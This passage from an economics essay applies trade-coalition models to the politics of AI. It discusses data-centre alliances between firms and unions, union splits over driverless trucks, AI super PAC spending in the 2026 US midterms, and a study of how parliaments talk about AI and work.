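The economist Stephen Magee tested the two models on an American trade bill from 1973. He compared what unions and management groups in the same industry asked Congress to do. *Trade, Turnover, and Tithing* (Magee, Davidson and Matusz, 2003) reports that they lobbied for the same kind of policy in 19 of 21 industries, as the Ricardo–Viner model implies. The other two industries fitted Stolper and Samuelson's theorem.

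Later studies gave mixed results. Industry and occupation also mattered in Britain's 1923 election, which was fought largely over tariffs, but in surveys of Americans in the 1990s, people's skill level predicted their views on trade better than their industry did. One proposed explanation is that people judge a law that may not last a decade by how it affects their present job, and trade in general by how it affects their wider prospects.

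Christopher Magee and colleagues suggest that job turnover also affects whether people lobby by class or by industry. Workers who would struggle to find a new job have reason to defend their industry, even if their skills would be useful elsewhere. Where people change jobs often, they have less to lose when one industry declines. The researchers compared campaign donations with job turnover in American manufacturing and found that lobbying followed class lines more closely in industries with high turnover.

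Hiscox (2002) carried out the longest test, in *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility*, using votes in Congress on 30 trade bills between 1824 and 1994. He first estimated how easily workers and capital could move between industries from differences in wages and profits. If workers can easily leave a low-paying industry for a high-paying one, the pay gap should close. By this measure, mobility rose for most of the nineteenth century, as railways made it easier to move and factories needed fewer specialised skills. It fell in the twentieth century, when newer technology required more specialised workers and equipment.

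Hiscox then tried to predict each vote with two models. The class model used the size of farming, manufacturing employment and manufacturing profits in a legislator's state. The industry model used the size of the state's main exporting and import-competing industries.

| Period | Mobility between industries | Fit of class model divided by fit of industry model, Senate | Better model in both chambers |
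|---|---|---|---|
| 1824–60 | Low but rising | 0.55 | Industry |
| 1875–1913 | High | 2.06 | Class |
| 1922–37 | Starting to fall | 1.23 | No clear winner |
| 1945–62 | Falling | 1.73 | No clear winner |
| 1970–94 | Low | 0.36 | Industry |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it covers only five periods, and much else changed in American politics over those 170 years. Hiscox calls the test indirect because he had no measure of mobility for each electoral district.

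One complication in applying his finding to AI is that in 1875–1913, when the class model did best, business and labour were mostly on the same side. Both tended to support the Republicans' high tariffs, while farmers opposed them. This fits Stolper and Samuelson's theorem, because the United States had plenty of land but was short of both capital and labour. High mobility can therefore produce class coalitions without setting owners against workers.

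### Data centres and driverless trucks

In September 2026 a group of companies and unions formed the American Infrastructure Alliance to resist moratoriums on building data centres. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), its backers include OpenAI, the private equity firm Blackstone, Blackstone's data-centre company QTS, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and five unions representing electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet-metal workers and insulators. The alliance planned its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, and offered to help write standards for data centres in return for avoiding bans.

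This is the kind of alliance Stephen Magee found in 1973. Blackstone earns money from data centres and electricians earn wages from building them, so a moratorium would hurt both. Electricians could switch to other work, such as wiring hospitals, more easily than a half-built data centre could be put to another use, but data centres have recently provided a large part of the building unions' work.

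Other unions have taken different positions. National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses, backs a moratorium, under which its members would not lose construction work. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want robotaxis and autonomous trucks to carry a human "safety operator". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, is pressing states to limit AI monitoring of workers and to require human oversight of AI decisions about health care. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor".

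The AFL-CIO comes closest to taking a class position. Its member unions, including the electricians' and plumbers' unions, can disagree about data centres but still agree about surveillance, because employers can monitor both electricians and clerks.

The Teamsters' fight is harder to fit into either trade model. Cheap imports hurt both a clothing firm's owner and its workers, because they reduce what the firm can charge. A driverless truck can save a trucking firm's owner money by replacing the driver, which gives owner and driver opposite interests even if neither can leave the industry. The Teamsters' most visible opponents are technology companies such as Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, but a trucking firm that hopes to buy driverless trucks has reason to side with those companies. A small firm that couldn't afford the trucks might side with the Teamsters.

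This suggests that an industry's owners and workers have reason to lobby together when a law mainly affects how much the industry can sell or build, but to oppose each other when it affects whether employers may replace or monitor their own staff. The trade models leave out this distinction.

Many opponents of data centres belong to neither side of an industry. In a poll for the alliance, 67% of people in Ohio viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. The balance reversed when the centres came with promises to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes, though the alliance had an interest in that result. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections. Politicians of both parties had already changed course. In August, the Republican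 governor of Texas halted approvals for new centres and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania tightened the rules. Residents who worry about their electricity bills have a reason to oppose a data centre whether their income comes from wages or dividends.

These coalitions show what groups want from the law, but they don't explain why firms adopt AI. For example, a bank that wants cheap computing power has reason to oppose a moratorium, regardless of what it plans to do with AI.

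### AI companies on opposite sides

AI companies and their investors also funded rival campaigns in the midterms, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave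 Public First $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation.

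After that, the networks became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most AI super PACs spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, which came from two Leading the Future super PACs and supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever network had supported them.

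Some tallies combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the two industries’ $250 million came from crypto (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), so those results are weak evidence about AI money alone.

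These losses don't prove that the money had no effect. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates had other reasons to lose. Donors may also give to candidates in safe seats to win goodwill rather than votes. White describes crypto groups spreading money across such seats to reward loyalty and improve their own win rates, and Sledge reports that the AI networks followed the crypto industry's model.

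The rivalry is evidence against the alliance claim, at least for the owners of AI companies. It doesn't fit a simple industry model either, because companies in the same industry took opposite sides. They disagreed mainly about safety rules and who should write them, not about wages or job cuts. Anthropic may have supported regulation because it was concerned about danger, because it hoped the rules would cost its rivals more, or both.

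The spending still partly supports the narrower class account that Krugman's worries about oligarchy suggest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the midterms. Very few people who live on wages could match even one of those donations. A small group can have far more political influence than everyone else even if its members disagree about how to use it.

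The music industry has been more united. The RIAA, which represents record companies, and SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union, both belong to the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition formed in 2023 to defend creative work against unlicensed use by AI. Both have supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill to give people control over digital copies of their voice and appearance. A record company's back catalogue and a singer's recognisable voice are worth much less outside entertainment, so the alliance between record companies and performers fits the Ricardo–Viner model well. The two sides may still disagree about how to divide any licence fees that AI companies pay.

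### Left and right in 33 parliaments

Parties divide along lines that look more like class. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers searched for words about AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that concerned work and to label whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted governments to do. They did not give the model the speaker's party. In a check of 538 speeches, the model's labels matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

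| What speakers wanted | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI and help with adopting it | 55.2% |
| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Radical-left parties described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and most often proposed regulation in response. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches, and mostly wanted investment. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat but were evenly divided between regulation and investment. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, and favoured investment overall.

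A class-based account would predict that left-wing parties worry more about workers, but also that the social democrats, historically the main parties of organised labour, would lead the opposition to AI. Radical-right parties also fit this account poorly. Earlier studies found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for these parties, yet the parties' speeches about AI resemble those of business-friendly conservatives. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about protection at work.

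Some of the demands for regulation also came from particular industries. Copyright and protections for creative work and the media made up 36.1% of the regulation category, more than safeguards against job losses (27.2%). Rules on automated management and human oversight, which could unite workers in many industries, made up only 13%. The investment category is also broad, as it includes spending on public services and national research, which left-wing parties can support without siding with employers.

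The study sorts speakers by party, so it can detect a division between left and right more easily than one between industries. A conservative from a town full of film studios might break with the party over copyright, and a socialist from a town with a large data-centre project might oppose a moratorium. To find such cases, researchers could use Hiscox's method to compare votes on AI laws with the jobs and industries in each legislator's district. Legislators also risk less by giving a speech than by casting a vote, and speeches about AI and work were still well below 1% of all speeches in 2026. Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition, which suggests that some of the criticism might soften if the critics took office.

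### Could general-purpose AI make the conflict more class-like?

Nobody has yet tested Hiscox's theory on AI, so any forecast is an inference from trade politics. One reason to expect more class conflict is that the same AI system can work in a bank, a law firm or a hospital. Workers who might once have moved to another industry would face the same competition there. If AI also lets beginners do work that used to need years of experience in one industry, people could change industries more easily, as they did when factories made craft skills less important. Computing power can also move between industries, since a data centre can serve a bank one day and a film studio the next.

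The distinction between selling and staffing also suggests that more fights could resemble the Teamsters' as more employers use AI to replace or monitor their own staff. Many of the most visible fights so far have been over building data centres and paying for creative work, where companies and workers share an interest.

There are also good reasons to expect industry conflict to continue. To change industries, workers have to find another job as well as be able to do it. Firms have been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, and Goldman Sachs found that displaced workers were taking longer to return to full-time work. If Magee and colleagues are right, workers who would struggle to find another job have more reason to defend the industry they are in. Capital may also be less mobile than it appears. Hiscox took large differences in profits between industries as a sign that capital couldn't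 easily move, and Nvidia's profits would be hard to sustain if investors could easily set up rival chipmakers.

Even if everyone could move freely, it isn't obvious which side workers would take. In the example with clothing and aircraft parts, return to the original prices of $30 and assume that world markets hold them there. If AI halves the labour needed for an aircraft part and costs nothing, wages fall from $10 to about $8.60 in both industries, while machine time rises to about $12.90. Aircraft firms expand, but what they mostly need is machines. If AI instead cuts the labour needed for a batch of clothing from two hours to an hour and a half, wages rise to $15 and machine time falls to $7.50, because the expanding industry needs mostly workers. Owners and workers have opposite interests in both cases, but in the second it is the workers who should want AI. (The example assumes that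 displaced workers find new jobs and that customers buy the extra clothing without a price cut.)

Labour might not act as one class either. Jackson and Kanik's model separates workers whom AI replaces from workers who build it. If both groups could move freely between industries, call-centre agents would share the same interests whatever industry they worked in, and so would engineers. Politics would then divide people by the work they do instead of by industry, but engineers could side with the owners of AI companies, much as factory workers and their employers once both supported the tariff that farmers opposed.
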